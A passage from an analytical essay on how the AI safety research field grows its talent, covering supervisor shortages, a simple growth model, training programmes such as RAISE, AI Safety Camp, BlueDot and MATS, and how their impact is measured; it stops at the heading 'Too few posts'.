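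The evidence better fits the prediction that researchers would return to their previous subjects, since many professors with small safety grants probably did so when the money ran out. A donor who wanted researchers to stay in safety would have had to keep funding the professors or fund students with no previous subject.

The pivot penalty is harder to apply to AI safety, because citations measure quality poorly in such a small field. In 2017, a paper on logical uncertainty had at most a few dozen specialist readers. A logician who moved into AI safety might have lost citations even if their new work was better. That loss would still have mattered to anyone who hoped for a university post, since hiring committees look at citations.

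How far people had to move from their previous research probably mattered more than the size of the field. A doctoral student in machine learning could start researching reward hacking without changing department, and by Xiang and colleagues' measure would not have changed subject. A biologist or an economist would have had to move much further, and so would a machine learning professor who wanted to work on MIRI's problems.

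Xiang and colleagues also found that a recommendation from someone in the new field may reduce the penalty for changing subject. An average change of subject lowered the chance of admission by about 1.1 percentage points among applicants without such a recommendation, but by only about 0.3 points among those with one. The difference was statistically significant on two of the study's three measures of distance, but not on the main one. A recommendation shows that an expert has seen the applicant's work and thinks it good enough. Few people could have written one for AI safety in 2017, and a student who had learned the subject alone from papers and forum posts had probably never met any of them.

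## How a shortage of supervisors limits growth

A student who learned AI safety alone in 2017 also had nobody to tell them early if they had chosen a bad problem. Researchers call the judgement needed to choose good problems research taste. MATS Research describes it as the ability to find promising directions, keep projects to a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance. It is hard to learn from papers, because they describe the problem somebody chose and rarely mention the ones they rejected.

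### What physicists could not learn from papers

The best-known evidence that some research skills pass only from person to person comes from physics. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new gas laser, the TEA laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had first built in 1968 and announced in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

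In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. A considerable literature soon appeared, but Collins met nobody who had built a working one from written sources alone. The successful groups had all visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had a member who had spent time in one.

Collins gave an example much later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). A physicist working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from there to the top electrode was too long, so its inductance was too high and the laser did not work. Visitors to a successful laboratory saw a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, and could copy it without knowing why it mattered.

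The experts did not fully understand the laser either. One laboratory gave others the equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that the electrodes had to be very precise. One group could not make them. Another filed them roughly from templates, an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

Physicists twice told Collins that they had tried and failed to learn how to build the laser from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. Everyone who successfully taught others had built one. Teaching took up a lot of the experts' time. One of the inventors travelled 86,000 miles in a year to conferences and lectures, and did no development work of his own that year.

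Collins warned that the case was not typical of science, because the field was new and much of the skill was visible in the apparatus. Competition also explains part of the result, since some physicists deliberately left out details, and one admitted that articles contained "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". AI safety researchers, by contrast, often publish their code, and Daniel Ziegler reproduced several learning algorithms mainly from papers before he joined OpenAI.

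However, choosing what to work on is harder to learn from papers than reproducing a result. A working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, so nobody doubted that it worked. Collins also studied physicists looking for gravitational waves, who could not agree on whether their detectors worked. Someone with a new idea about corrigibility similarly has no simple test of whether the idea would work on a far more advanced system. They need the opinion of people who have seen many such ideas fail.

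### A simple model of growth

If people learn this judgement from supervisors, the number of supervisors limits how many others can learn it. Suppose that each supervisor trains *k* people at a time for *T* years. A share *f* of them stay in the field, and a share *g* of those who stay become supervisors. If a share *d* of existing supervisors leave each year, the number of supervisors grows at an annual rate of

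*r* = *kfg*/*T* − *d*.

As an illustration, suppose each professor supervises two doctoral students at a time for four years each, half of the graduates stay in the field, and half of those become supervisors. If no supervisors leave, their number grows by 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 4, or 12.5% a year, and doubles in about 5.5 years. If 5% leave each year, growth falls to 7.5% and doubling takes about nine years.

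Few people are ready to supervise research after six months of training, so a six-month fellowship may not add supervisors any faster than a doctorate does. With the same values for *k*, *f* and *g* as the doctorate, the number of supervisors would grow by 100% a year and double in about eight months. If only one in ten of those who stay become supervisors, growth is 20% a year. If one in 16 do, it is 12.5%, the same as for the doctorate.

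Doubling *k*, *f* or *g* has the same effect in the formula, but *g* matters most in practice because it can vary most. The share who stay, *f*, can at most double from 0.5, and supervisors who take on too many students teach each of them less well. The share who become supervisors, *g*, could be anything from a half after a good doctorate to almost nothing after a short course. Shorter training therefore speeds up growth only if *g* falls by less than *T* does.

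The formula also assumes that people start supervising immediately. If *L* years pass between the start of someone's training and their first student, this year's new supervisors come from the smaller group that began training *L* years ago. With no departures, the growth rate is then the solution of

*r* = (*kfg*/*T*) × *e*<sup>−*rL*</sup>.

In the table, *L* is 7 years for the doctorate and 3.5 years for the fellowship. Both figures include the three more years of research experience that people are assumed to need after their training.

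| Route | Share who become supervisors (*g*) | Growth without delay | Growth with delay | Doubling time with delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 0.5 | 12.5% | 7.4% | 9.3 years |
| Fellowship | 0.5 | 100% | 32% | 2.1 years |
| Fellowship | 0.1 | 20% | 13% | 5.4 years |

The delay reduces growth most when growth would otherwise be fast. It also makes donors wait years for results. If a donor had paid for a doctorate that began in 2017, the student would have started supervising others in about 2024.

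There are some real figures for *f* and *k*. MATS, which runs the best-known fellowship, reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, doubts that most other fellowships match that rate, especially short or remote ones, because MATS is unusually prestigious. Some of the alumni would have joined the field anyway.

MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows and 7 mentors, so *k*, the number of fellows per mentor, was about 4.4. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. MATS therefore grew mainly by finding more mentors. The number of fellows varies widely between mentors, and one of them, Neel Nanda, has worked with about 60 over the years.

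No comparable figures exist for *g*, but the delay may be shorter than three years. SPAR, a part-time remote programme, usually looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS fellow, so someone could finish one fellowship and soon supervise in another. Such mentors can teach people how to run experiments and write papers, but they have had little time to learn which of the problems they chose were good choices.

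### Why universities supplied few supervisors

In most sciences, professors train doctoral students, some of whom become professors themselves. Dewey pointed out in 2017 that AI safety lacked professors to take on students. The field's largest research group, MIRI, was an independent institute with no doctoral programme. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley had doctoral students, but it opened only in 2016, so students who began in its first year were very unlikely to finish before 2020.

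AI safety had few supervisors partly because of its reputation, which would have deterred most young academics from building a career in it. David Krueger, now a professor in Montreal, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics had dismissed the subject as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

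Independent institutes could hire people without the usual degrees and let them work for years on questions that no journal recognised. They could also move faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Researchers who expect very powerful AI within two years may not want to wait that long.

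In 2017, a language model needed only a handful of chips, and a university could easily have trained one. The cost of computers therefore does not explain the choices made that year, although people now often cite it as an additional reason. In 2025, training a leading model took more than 100,000 specialised chips.

*The role of academia in AI Safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that universities offer an environment for mentoring, and that researchers who have to publish must turn vague worries into concrete problems. Several readers disagreed. One thought the pressure to publish would push people towards small problems they could solve with current systems. Another warned that a university might accept money for a chair in AI safety and then spend it on whatever its professors were already doing. A grant to a particular professor for a particular project would be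 easier to judge.

The readers also disagreed about how much universities had contributed so far. One pointed out that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had made most of the progress in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a trained network produces its answers. The reply was that SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's predictions, came from universities. Another reader expected graduate students to get better mentorship at universities than at nonprofits, but to spend most of their university time on irrelevant problems.

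If that is right, the answer may be, as the essay suggests, to define parts of the subject clearly enough for experienced researchers from other areas to work on them. In the model, they would add to the number of supervisors without the field having to train them first. A field with 20 supervisors and 12.5% annual growth trains two or three new ones a year. If it also persuaded five established professors a year to take safety students, it would gain about three times as many.

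These professors would know how to run a project, but they might be poor judges of whether it mattered for safety. Hill and colleagues' results on researchers who change field suggest that the professors' first safety work would often be weaker than their earlier work. Still, some professors respond to demand from students. According to Transformer, Saphra and a colleague wrote in 2024 that the need for advisers had pushed some language researchers to take up mechanistic interpretability.

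MIRI's kind of work probably had no good alternative to an independent institute, since few professors could have supervised it. The case for independent institutes was weaker in machine learning, where Dewey thought universities already had people with the right skills. More grants for those professors in 2017 could have produced a substantial number of supervisors by the early 2020s.

### Two thousand fellows a year

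Fellowships have since become the usual way into the field. Zurek reports that 2,000 to 2,500 people should finish research fellowships in 2026. 80,000 Hours credits the lower figure to Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run training programmes. The technical field probably has 1,100 to 1,700 full-time equivalents, so the programmes may train more people in one year than the whole field employs. But some fellows work on policy, and people who attend two programmes may be counted twice.

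If an average fellowship lasts three months, there are 500 to 625 fellows at any one time. With two fellows per supervisor, the programmes need 250 to 310 supervisors, or roughly 15 to 30% of the technical field. This is possible only because supervision usually takes a few hours a week and is not a full-time job. MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, and SPAR's mentors give between two and ten hours a week in total. At three hours a week per fellow, including time to read drafts, supervising all the fellows would take as much time as about 40 to 50 full-time jobs.

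The field can therefore supervise this many fellows, but probably not as many new employees. Suppose that 2,000 people finish fellowships and three-quarters of them, or 1,500, want to stay. Suppose also that 300 people can supervise junior staff, each can take two at a time, and a junior researcher needs two years of close supervision. There is then room for 300 newcomers a year, or one in five of those who want to stay. Even with twice as many supervisors, most of the fellows would not find a supervised job. The hiring managers interviewed by MATS Research described the same limit, since supervision gets worse when a senior researcher takes on too many juniors.

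Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that applications from would-be MATS mentors were growing by 50% a year and applications from would-be fellows even faster, but "deployed research talent" by only 25%. In the model, the doctoral route produces supervisors at half that rate, so a field could not grow by 25% a year for long without other sources of supervisors, such as fellowships, companies and established professors.

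Applications from mentors also cast some doubt on the idea of a shortage. In the comments on his essay, Kidd wrote that MATS had accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for its winter 2026 programme. Evidently, many people are willing to supervise a fellow for a few months. Some of those MATS turned down may have lacked the necessary judgement, but it may also have turned down good supervisors because it had no room for them.

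One commenter argued that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real technical problems and replaced them with others who worked on easy but useless ones. Kidd described the change as a move from theory to experiments, and said that mentors' ratings of their fellows had consistently improved. Those ratings don't show whether the mentors choose good problems, because a mentor with poor judgement about problems might still give high marks to a fellow who carries out the work well. If the commenter is right, the number of supervisors could grow quickly without adding many people with good research taste.

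### Research managers

Some programmes try to save supervisors' time by hiring research managers, who keep projects on track without leading the science. At MATS, research managers meet most fellows and mentors every week to help with planning, obstacles and coordination. *About my Job*, an account of the role, lists weekly goals, checks on well-being, reviews of papers and help with job applications as parts of the work. *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months* prefers the title "research coach" and says the most important quality is enjoying helping other people, ahead of wanting to do research. The AI Safety Camp, another training programme, saved experts' time by using them as advisers.

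In the model, research managers raise *k*. Suppose a supervisor has eight hours a week for students and spends four on each, including two on planning, progress and careers. If a research manager takes over those two hours, the supervisor can train four students instead of two. With the inputs used for the doctorate, growth doubles from 12.5% to 25% a year.

Research managers are less likely to raise *g*. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) says that they often don't need to be great researchers, and recommends the job to project managers and executive coaches. That is reasonable for planning and coaching, but *About my Job* also mentions "pseudo-mentorship", which includes advice on whether a research direction is tractable and serves the aims of AI safety. Collins's physicists could not learn to build the laser from people who had never built one, and a manager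 without research experience may also be unable to teach this kind of judgement. One of Kidd's critics similarly complained that almost nobody on MATS's staff was a great researcher, and that this made the programme harder to steer.

Employers want more research managers. 80,000 Hours, drawing on a conversation with Kidd, calls research management a "substantial bottleneck". The job requires management experience and some knowledge of AI safety, and most people who care about the subject would rather do research themselves. In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team, quoted in the comments on *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, already called managers its most important hire and expected a lack of management capacity to limit its growth.

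In March 2026, MATS was looking for someone to lead a team of research managers. MATS's *Senior Research Manager* (2026) requires at least three years of management experience and two in a technical industry. Many people outside AI safety meet those requirements. They would need months to learn about the field, whereas a new supervisor needs years of research experience. Money can therefore probably relieve the shortage of research managers much faster than the shortage of supervisors.

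## Courses and camps built to lower the barrier

After 2017, several groups ran programmes to shorten or guide people's preparation for AI safety work. If long, unguided preparation had kept capable people out of the field, these programmes should have brought more of them in. Their results test that explanation only roughly, because a programme can fail through its own mistakes, and people who finish a successful one might have joined the field anyway.

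### Alfrink's course

Alfrink's project began as Accelerating AI Safety Adoption in Academia (AASAA). Volunteers would condense the field into an open online course to reduce research debt. They would then use the course to persuade universities to teach the subject, which would give students the exposure they lacked. In the comments on *Announcing AASAA*, Alfrink admitted that the plan for academics was "still a bit vague". By early 2018 the project, now called RAISE, was aimed at people who already cared about AI safety, and it closed before it reached the universities.

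LessWrong's wiki page on RAISE describes the path Alfrink hoped to see by 2020. A reader would finish a popular article on superintelligence, follow a link to lessons on the necessary mathematics, and go on to a course on subjects such as corrigibility and value learning. Software would mark most assignments. A few would be open research problems, and a recruiter would read the answers to find promising students. Everyone who finished would get a certificate.

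Volunteers wrote the course material in a weekly study group, where they summarised papers, drew mind maps, divided each topic into short videos and drafted the scripts. Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, revised the scripts and filmed the lectures, writing on a transparent board while facing the camera. At separate meetings, volunteers wrote exercises and tested one another's. Volunteers didn't need technical knowledge to join, so many of them were learning the subject as they wrote.

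After nine months, the team building an AI safety course had nine summaries, four mind maps, twelve scripts, four recorded talks and one prototype lesson. In *Raising funds to establish a new AI safety charity* (2018), the team estimated that at that pace it would need another six months to cover corrigibility and more than five years to cover all of AI safety. Volunteers came and went, and training new ones took time from writing. The team asked for $30,000 to fund the next year and hoped that a paid content developer would help it finish the course within two years.

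A commenter asked why RAISE did not instead make it easier for computer science doctoral students to work on safety. Alfrink thought both approaches were valid but that universities were too bureaucratic to change without enormous effort.

RAISE later moved to the EA Hotel, which gave researchers free accommodation in Blackpool, and grew to the equivalent of about four people working full time. In early 2019 it launched two series of lessons, each requiring about a day of study a week. The first ran for ten weeks and covered inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from their behaviour. The second ran for four weeks and covered a proposal for training AI systems with help from earlier versions of themselves, drawing largely on essays by the researcher Paul Christiano.

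### Why RAISE closed

The team tested the course in April 2019 and found no positive result. *Our plan for 2019-2020* (2019) reports that there were few participants, their results varied widely, and nobody had tested their knowledge beforehand. The team blamed the lack of a pre-test partly on a funder's one-month deadline. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a good course would have helped.

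In *RAISE post-mortem* (November 2019), Alfrink instead attributed the closure to problems with funding and organisation. More than 80 people had volunteered, but most did not turn up consistently. Donations paid for about one person on a low wage, and RAISE never had enough money for more than two months ahead. Alfrink spent nearly all the available time on administration and could review little of the material. When RAISE began, Alfrink was an undergraduate with 10 to 15 spare hours a week, no committed co-founder, no contacts among funders and little technical knowledge of AI safety.

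The course's future was decided when a major safety research organisation stopped its experimental funding and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement, rejected an application. The fund's representatives told Alfrink that they strongly agreed with the aim but did not think the course was developing well enough. Someone else in the field said that AI safety needed to grow in quality more than quantity, because it already had plenty of poor research.

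RAISE's history complicates the claim that AI safety had more money than people. The Long-Term Future Fund did not seem short of money, yet RAISE, which was meant to supply more researchers, sought funding two months at a time for two years. Donors apparently lacked projects they trusted, which is compatible with Todd's account, but people who wanted to train newcomers could still be very short of money.

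In November 2021, Alfrink compared RAISE with AGI Safety Fundamentals, a new course from Cambridge that seemed likely to succeed. The Cambridge team had used existing readings and concentrated on delivering the course. Alfrink was surprised that nobody around RAISE had thought of this. Fewer good readings were available in 2017, but the comparison suggests that newcomers needed a reading list and people to discuss it with at least as much as they needed new explanations.

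### Could a course produce good researchers?

Some people had doubted RAISE from the beginning. After it closed, Leong asked them for their reasons in *Why were people skeptical about RAISE?* (2019).

Peter McCluskey thought the most valuable work would come from new paradigms and questions nobody had asked, and that the skills for this were hard to teach. He expected that RAISE's students would at best struggle to become typical MIRI researchers, whereas he thought MIRI needed unusually good ones. Richard Ngo replied that typical MIRI researchers were already unusually good compared with researchers in general. McCluskey then explained that he meant people who could pass for MIRI researchers but would be no more productive than the average one there. This objection is much weaker, because in a field of about 50 people, one more average researcher would have been a 2% increase.

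The originality argument is strongest for work like MIRI's, where most of the difficulty was in finding the right question. It is weaker for machine learning, where safety teams also needed engineers to run experiments that others had designed.

Leong also mentioned the view that anyone able to contribute would not need a course. This overlooks able people who could not afford to study alone without pay. A course can also save time for people who would have managed without it. Ryan Kidd took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course and then joined the MATS pilot programme, which he later helped to run. His case shows that able people do take such courses, though it does not prove that he needed either.

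Other critics objected to RAISE itself. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, wanted newcomers to get up to speed more easily but pointed out that mathematics courses already existed. He thought mathematical thinking, such as the ability to prove a theorem from first principles, mattered much more than knowing the theorem. Oliver Habryka, a grant-maker at the Long-Term Future Fund, said the team had neither done alignment research nor mastered the background it was trying to teach, and so chose obvious topics over useful ones. If Habryka was right, a good course needed to be written by experienced researchers, who had the least time.

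### The AI Safety Camp

Remmelt Ellen and Nandi Schoots, who both worked on RAISE, helped organise the first AI Safety Camp in 2018. The camp addressed the shortage of supervisors more directly. Participants would learn by doing research together, so that experts would need to spend only a few hours on each team.

*AI Safety Research Camp* (2018) proposed a camp for about 20 people in teams of three to five. Each team would choose a question, work on it online and then meet in person to write up the results. An adviser would spend one or two sessions of several hours helping to choose the project, and about as long on the draft. At four three-hour sessions per team, five teams would need 60 hours of advice in total, or three hours per participant. A supervisor in one of today's programmes might spend that long on one fellow in a week.

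This saving limited what the teams could study. The organisers wanted questions that were close to published work, easy to divide among several people and quick to answer. They knew such questions favoured small extensions of earlier research over new approaches, but accepted this because they hoped to produce researchers who would take more risks later.

According to *The first AI Safety Camp & onwards* (2018), 32 people applied to the camp, and the organisers accepted 25, of whom 21 could come. The five teams prepared online for about six weeks, then spent ten days together on Gran Canaria in April 2018. The camp cost €11,572, or about €550 per participant, excluding some expenses the organisers paid themselves.

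The proposal had set its targets for a larger camp in July, but the April camp grew until the organisers judged it by the same standards:

| Target | Position in June 2018 |
|---|---|
| Three of five teams have a promising first draft at the end of the camp | One team was writing a paper |
| Within six months, three drafts that the research community finds promising | Too early to say |
| Within a year, three participants have funding or a research role | Met within a month |

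The quick success on funding is less impressive than it looks because Christiano had given a grant to one team, which could have had enough members to meet the target by itself. Many participants were also already junior researchers or had decided on their careers before they came. At least two of the 21 people (about 10%) changed their plans towards AI safety because of the camp, and eight others reported more motivation or confidence.

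The camp was also affected by the shortage of experts. Many senior researchers were slow to answer requests for advice. Their answers might come too late if the organisers waited until the teams had chosen their topics, but writing earlier would mean approaching people who specialised in something else. Most of the organisers were exhausted afterwards and did not plan to lead another camp, so some of the participants took over.

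When AI Safety Camp advertised its second camp, in Prague that October, a commenter asked for evidence that it would achieve more than ordinary academic research. The commenter suggested paying established academics to employ and guide junior researchers instead. Another reader replied that AI alignment was not yet well accepted in universities and public grants would take longer to obtain. Neither had data on which approach produced more researchers.

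By 2025, AI Safety Camp had listed $1.4 million in later grants to projects that started there. Three projects received more than four-fifths of the money, with the most, $594,000, going to one on policy proposals for high-risk AI. The camp's total effect is therefore hard to judge from a typical project. The organisers were also struggling to fund the camp. They thought the field's main shortages had shifted to organisational management and money for salaries.

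### How many careers the camp changed

The most detailed outside assessment came from Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research in January 2024. They looked up 101 participants from the fourth to sixth camps and found that 48 had published something on AI or AI safety, but many had done so before attending. Only 21 had no earlier publications in the area and later published something unrelated to their camp project.

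Holton and Yagudin then removed people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields. That left eight, or 7.9%, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. They estimated with 70% confidence that 5 to 10% of participants became safety researchers because of the camp.

Their survey was less useful. Only 24 people replied, about a tenth of all participants. Four called the camp pivotal, which is 17% of respondents but only 1.6% of all participants if nobody else would have said the same. People with very good or very bad experiences may also have been more likely to reply.

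If the camp had an annual budget of $60,000 to $300,000 and 100 participants a year, each additional researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000. Holton and Yagudin gave $12,000 to $30,000 as their main range. The Long-Term Future Fund paid an average of $53,000 a year to people learning the necessary skills. The camp would be cheap by comparison, but it tends to reach people at an earlier stage, and someone may need several kinds of support before they can do useful research.

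The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and Arb's directors, including Yagudin, had attended the camp. Holton led the work and investigated independently. Holton expected to find hardly anyone whose career had really changed, but was surprised to find several clear cases. One alumnus at Apollo Research, commenting on *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, thought no other formal programme could have brought them into the field.

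### BlueDot Impact and MATS

AGI Safety Fundamentals later became part of BlueDot Impact. BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* advertised a 2023 version with eight weeks of reading and online discussions, followed by a four-week project. It took about four hours a week, so participants could keep their jobs and avoid much of the financial risk that Alfrink had described. The discussion groups also meant they did not have to study alone.

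BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* is unusually clear about how many participants might have entered the field anyway. BlueDot received 450 applications in 2022 and offered 342 places, at a cost of about £440 per student. It judged from application forms that 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. Using public profiles and a survey in January 2024, it found that 123 were now working on it roughly full time.

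Of the 105 additional people, 85 already wanted to work in the field when they applied. The other 20 had planned something else or had no plans, and BlueDot believed that most of them would not be in AI safety without the course. The course cost about £150,000 in total, or about £1,400 for each of the 105 and £7,500 for each of the 20.

Even some of those 20 might have entered anyway, since public interest in AI rose sharply between early 2022 and 2024 and there were many more safety jobs. But the course may have given some of the 85 the confidence to act on plans they would otherwise have dropped.

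BlueDot also had trouble finding enough discussion leaders in 2022. It now recruits people who work half-time to full-time and each lead five to ten courses. This is much easier to expand than supervision by researchers, and helps explain how BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people. 80,000 Hours argues that if the courses made each of the nearly 1,000 alumni now in full-time safety jobs about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot would be responsible for nearly 100 careers. BlueDot's own estimate for 2022 was higher than this assumed 10%, at up to 20 of 123 (16%).

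MATS takes newcomers at a later stage than RAISE did and gives them several months of research under an experienced mentor, which RAISE could not provide. After the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS reported that limited access to mentors and collaborators was among the obstacles that had decreased most. This is consistent with the view that people needed supervision as well as better reading material.

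MATS says that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security, and that around 10% have co-founded organisations. These percentages depend on which alumni are counted. In 2024, 72 alumni of its first four programmes, or 46%, answered a survey that MATS used to assess its impact. Of these, 78% were doing alignment work, including 29% who were working independently.

A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni in total. The true share working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents did, to 90%, if all of them did. It is probably well inside that range, because people who leave a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, but some still do.

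MATS reports that 78% of respondents to the same survey said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. On timing, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. The 78% figure does not show how many respondents chose "possibly", the weaker answer. Alumni may also find it hard to imagine what they would have done if MATS had turned them down.

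### What people in the field said had influenced them

In 2023, Coefficient Giving, a funder then called Open Philanthropy, surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, so the sample was not limited to one programme's alumni. It asked them for the four most important influences on their careers, and they could write any answer, including "my partner", according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026).

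Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team funded. 80,000 Hours gives the figure as "over 60%" and describes it as the share who cited a specific field-building project. The individual answers are more informative:

| Influence | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
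| MATS | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online | 2% |

The figures for MATS and the online course are low partly because the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when both were new. Some university groups also taught the AI Safety Fundamentals readings, and their members might have credited the group rather than the course. Even so, most of the common answers were ways to discover the subject and meet people who took it seriously. They taught little of the logic or machine learning that newcomers needed. The survey therefore supports Alfrink's argument about exposure better than it supports the argument about specialised learning.

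Bergal warned that the sample might not be representative. Coefficient Giving had found some respondents through the organisations whose influence it wanted to measure, and respondents who knew it was running the survey may have thought first of programmes it funded. A more basic problem is that the survey mostly reached people who had entered the field or looked likely to. Former members of university groups who were working in the field could have named those groups equally often whether the groups had persuaded half their members to stay or one in a hundred.

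Several programmes and people can also contribute to the same success. Marius Hobbhahn told Bergal that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS, but he also credited personal grants, early contacts and Apollo's first donors. AI Safety Camp lists two of Apollo's founders among its alumni. Each programme may have been necessary, but adding up their successes would count Apollo more than once.

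### The missing comparison group

A programme's effect on the size of the field depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose that *N* people attend, a share *p*₁ of them later work in AI safety, and a share *p*₀ would have done so anyway. Let *s* be the share of the extra recruits' posts that employers would otherwise have filled with someone equally good. The number of useful additions is then

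*N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × (1 − *s*).

A programme that places 80 of 100 fellows in the field may add ten people to it or only one. If 60 of the 80 would have entered anyway, the programme adds 20 people, but the gain falls to ten if employers would have filled half of those 20 posts equally well without it. If 75 would have entered anyway and employers could have filled four of the other five posts equally well, the gain is one.

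*p*₀ is likely to be high because programmes choose applicants who already seem likely to succeed. Thomas-Walters (2026) notes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People with that much determination might well have found another way into the field.

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, examined 17 training programmes, including MATS, BlueDot and the AI Safety Camp. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results, and only one gave a full cost per outcome. BlueDot advertised that 25% of graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, without defining the term or saying how many graduates it had counted.

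The estimates that come closest to an effect are therefore judgements about individual careers:

| Programme | People studied | In the field afterwards | Entry credited to the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, fourth to sixth | 101 | 48 with publications on AI or AI safety | 8, or 7.9% |
| BlueDot, 2022 course | 342 | 123 in roughly full-time work | At most 20, or 5.8% |

The last two figures agree, which is encouraging, but both depend on the same kind of guess about what people would otherwise have done. They also leave out people who entered sooner or did better work because of the programme.

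Thomas-Walters proposed comparing applicants who only just got in with those who narrowly missed out. Their application scores would be nearly equal, so a difference in their later careers would probably come from the programme. Eighteen months later, researchers could use mostly public profiles to check who worked full time on AI safety. Other researchers have used similar methods to study early-career grants and a start-up accelerator. BlueDot could have made a rougher comparison in 2024 by looking up the 108 applicants it had not offered places in 2022, though they were probably weaker on average than those it accepted.

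Small groups make a programme's effect hard to measure. If 60 fellows and 60 near misses each had about a 50% chance of entering the field, the margin of error on the difference would be about 18 percentage points. A programme that raised the chance by ten points could easily appear to have no effect. With 600 in each group, the margin would fall to about six points, which is why Thomas-Walters recommended pooling data from several programmes.

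Rejected applicants may also join another fellowship. Comparing them with MATS fellows would then measure the advantage of MATS over the next best programme, which could make fellowships as a whole look less useful than they are. Kidd argued that the alternative to MATS for many junior researchers was to apply for a grant, move to a research centre and hope to find a mentor.

Staff at ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, also objected that a study of borderline applicants would miss the best participants. They expected the top three people in a group of 15 to achieve more than the other twelve combined. When another commenter made a similar point, Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest people were also the most likely to succeed without help; nobody knows which effect is larger.

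In the same discussion, Kidd said that MATS aimed mainly to speed up strong people's careers, whether or not they would have entered the field eventually. He opposed assigning places at random because mentors volunteer their time and want to choose their own fellows, and because he expected very powerful AI within a few years. If he is right about the timing, an extra year of someone's work could be very valuable. But counting alumni in safety jobs would treat a person who entered the field a year early as a whole new researcher, when the program had added only one year of work.

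These objections do not apply to a study of past applications, which would not change who gets a place. Kidd said Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail but never published the results. ML4Good published its own assessment after reading the audit and plans to add a comparison group for its next intake. The closest study Thomas-Walters found, by Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024), compared changes among people who did and did not attend effective altruism conferences. These conferences are much less intensive than a fellowship.

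Comparing applicants cannot reveal *s*, because only employers know whom else they could have hired. Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers who else had reached the final stage and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. None of the 17 programmes had published answers to these questions.

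## Why posts stay unfilled when hundreds apply

Training newcomers grows the field only if employers then hire them. In 2026, safety organisations attracted far more applicants than in 2017 but still reported posts they could not fill. One organisation received 670 applications for one special projects post, and others left positions open for months.

The field may have too few posts or too few experienced applicants, or employers may fail to recognise good applicants. If the field lacked only posts, employers would fill every vacancy quickly. If it lacked experienced applicants, junior posts would fill easily and senior ones would stay open. If employers were overlooking good applicants, many of the people they rejected would do the job about as well as those they hired.

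### What a low acceptance rate means

According to Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, which makes them harder to enter than Ivy League universities. That figure comes from Zurek's own unpublished research. MATS accepts a larger share. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* covers the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026:

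| Stage | Applicants | Applicants per offer |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 17.5 |
| Reached the final stage, where mentors review applications | 804 | 6.4 |
| Got a test or interview from at least one mentor | 519 | 4.1 |
| Made at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 | 1.5 |
| Received an offer | 126 | 1.0 |

MATS made offers to 5.7% of applicants in 2026, having accepted 33% in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. If its 31 fellows in 2022 were 33% of applicants, about 94 people applied. On that estimate, MATS had roughly 23 times as many applicants by 2026 for four times as many places.

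Acceptance rates exaggerate how hard it is to get into at least one fellowship, because people apply to several. If 1,000 people all apply to the same eight fellowships, each with 30 places, every fellowship accepts 3% of its applicants, but 240 people get a place. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025), a technical applicant, reports spending 22 hours on applying to MATS alone. yeedrag still recommends taking care over the general MATS application, because other fellowships ask similar questions and applicants can reuse their answers.

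### Too few posts

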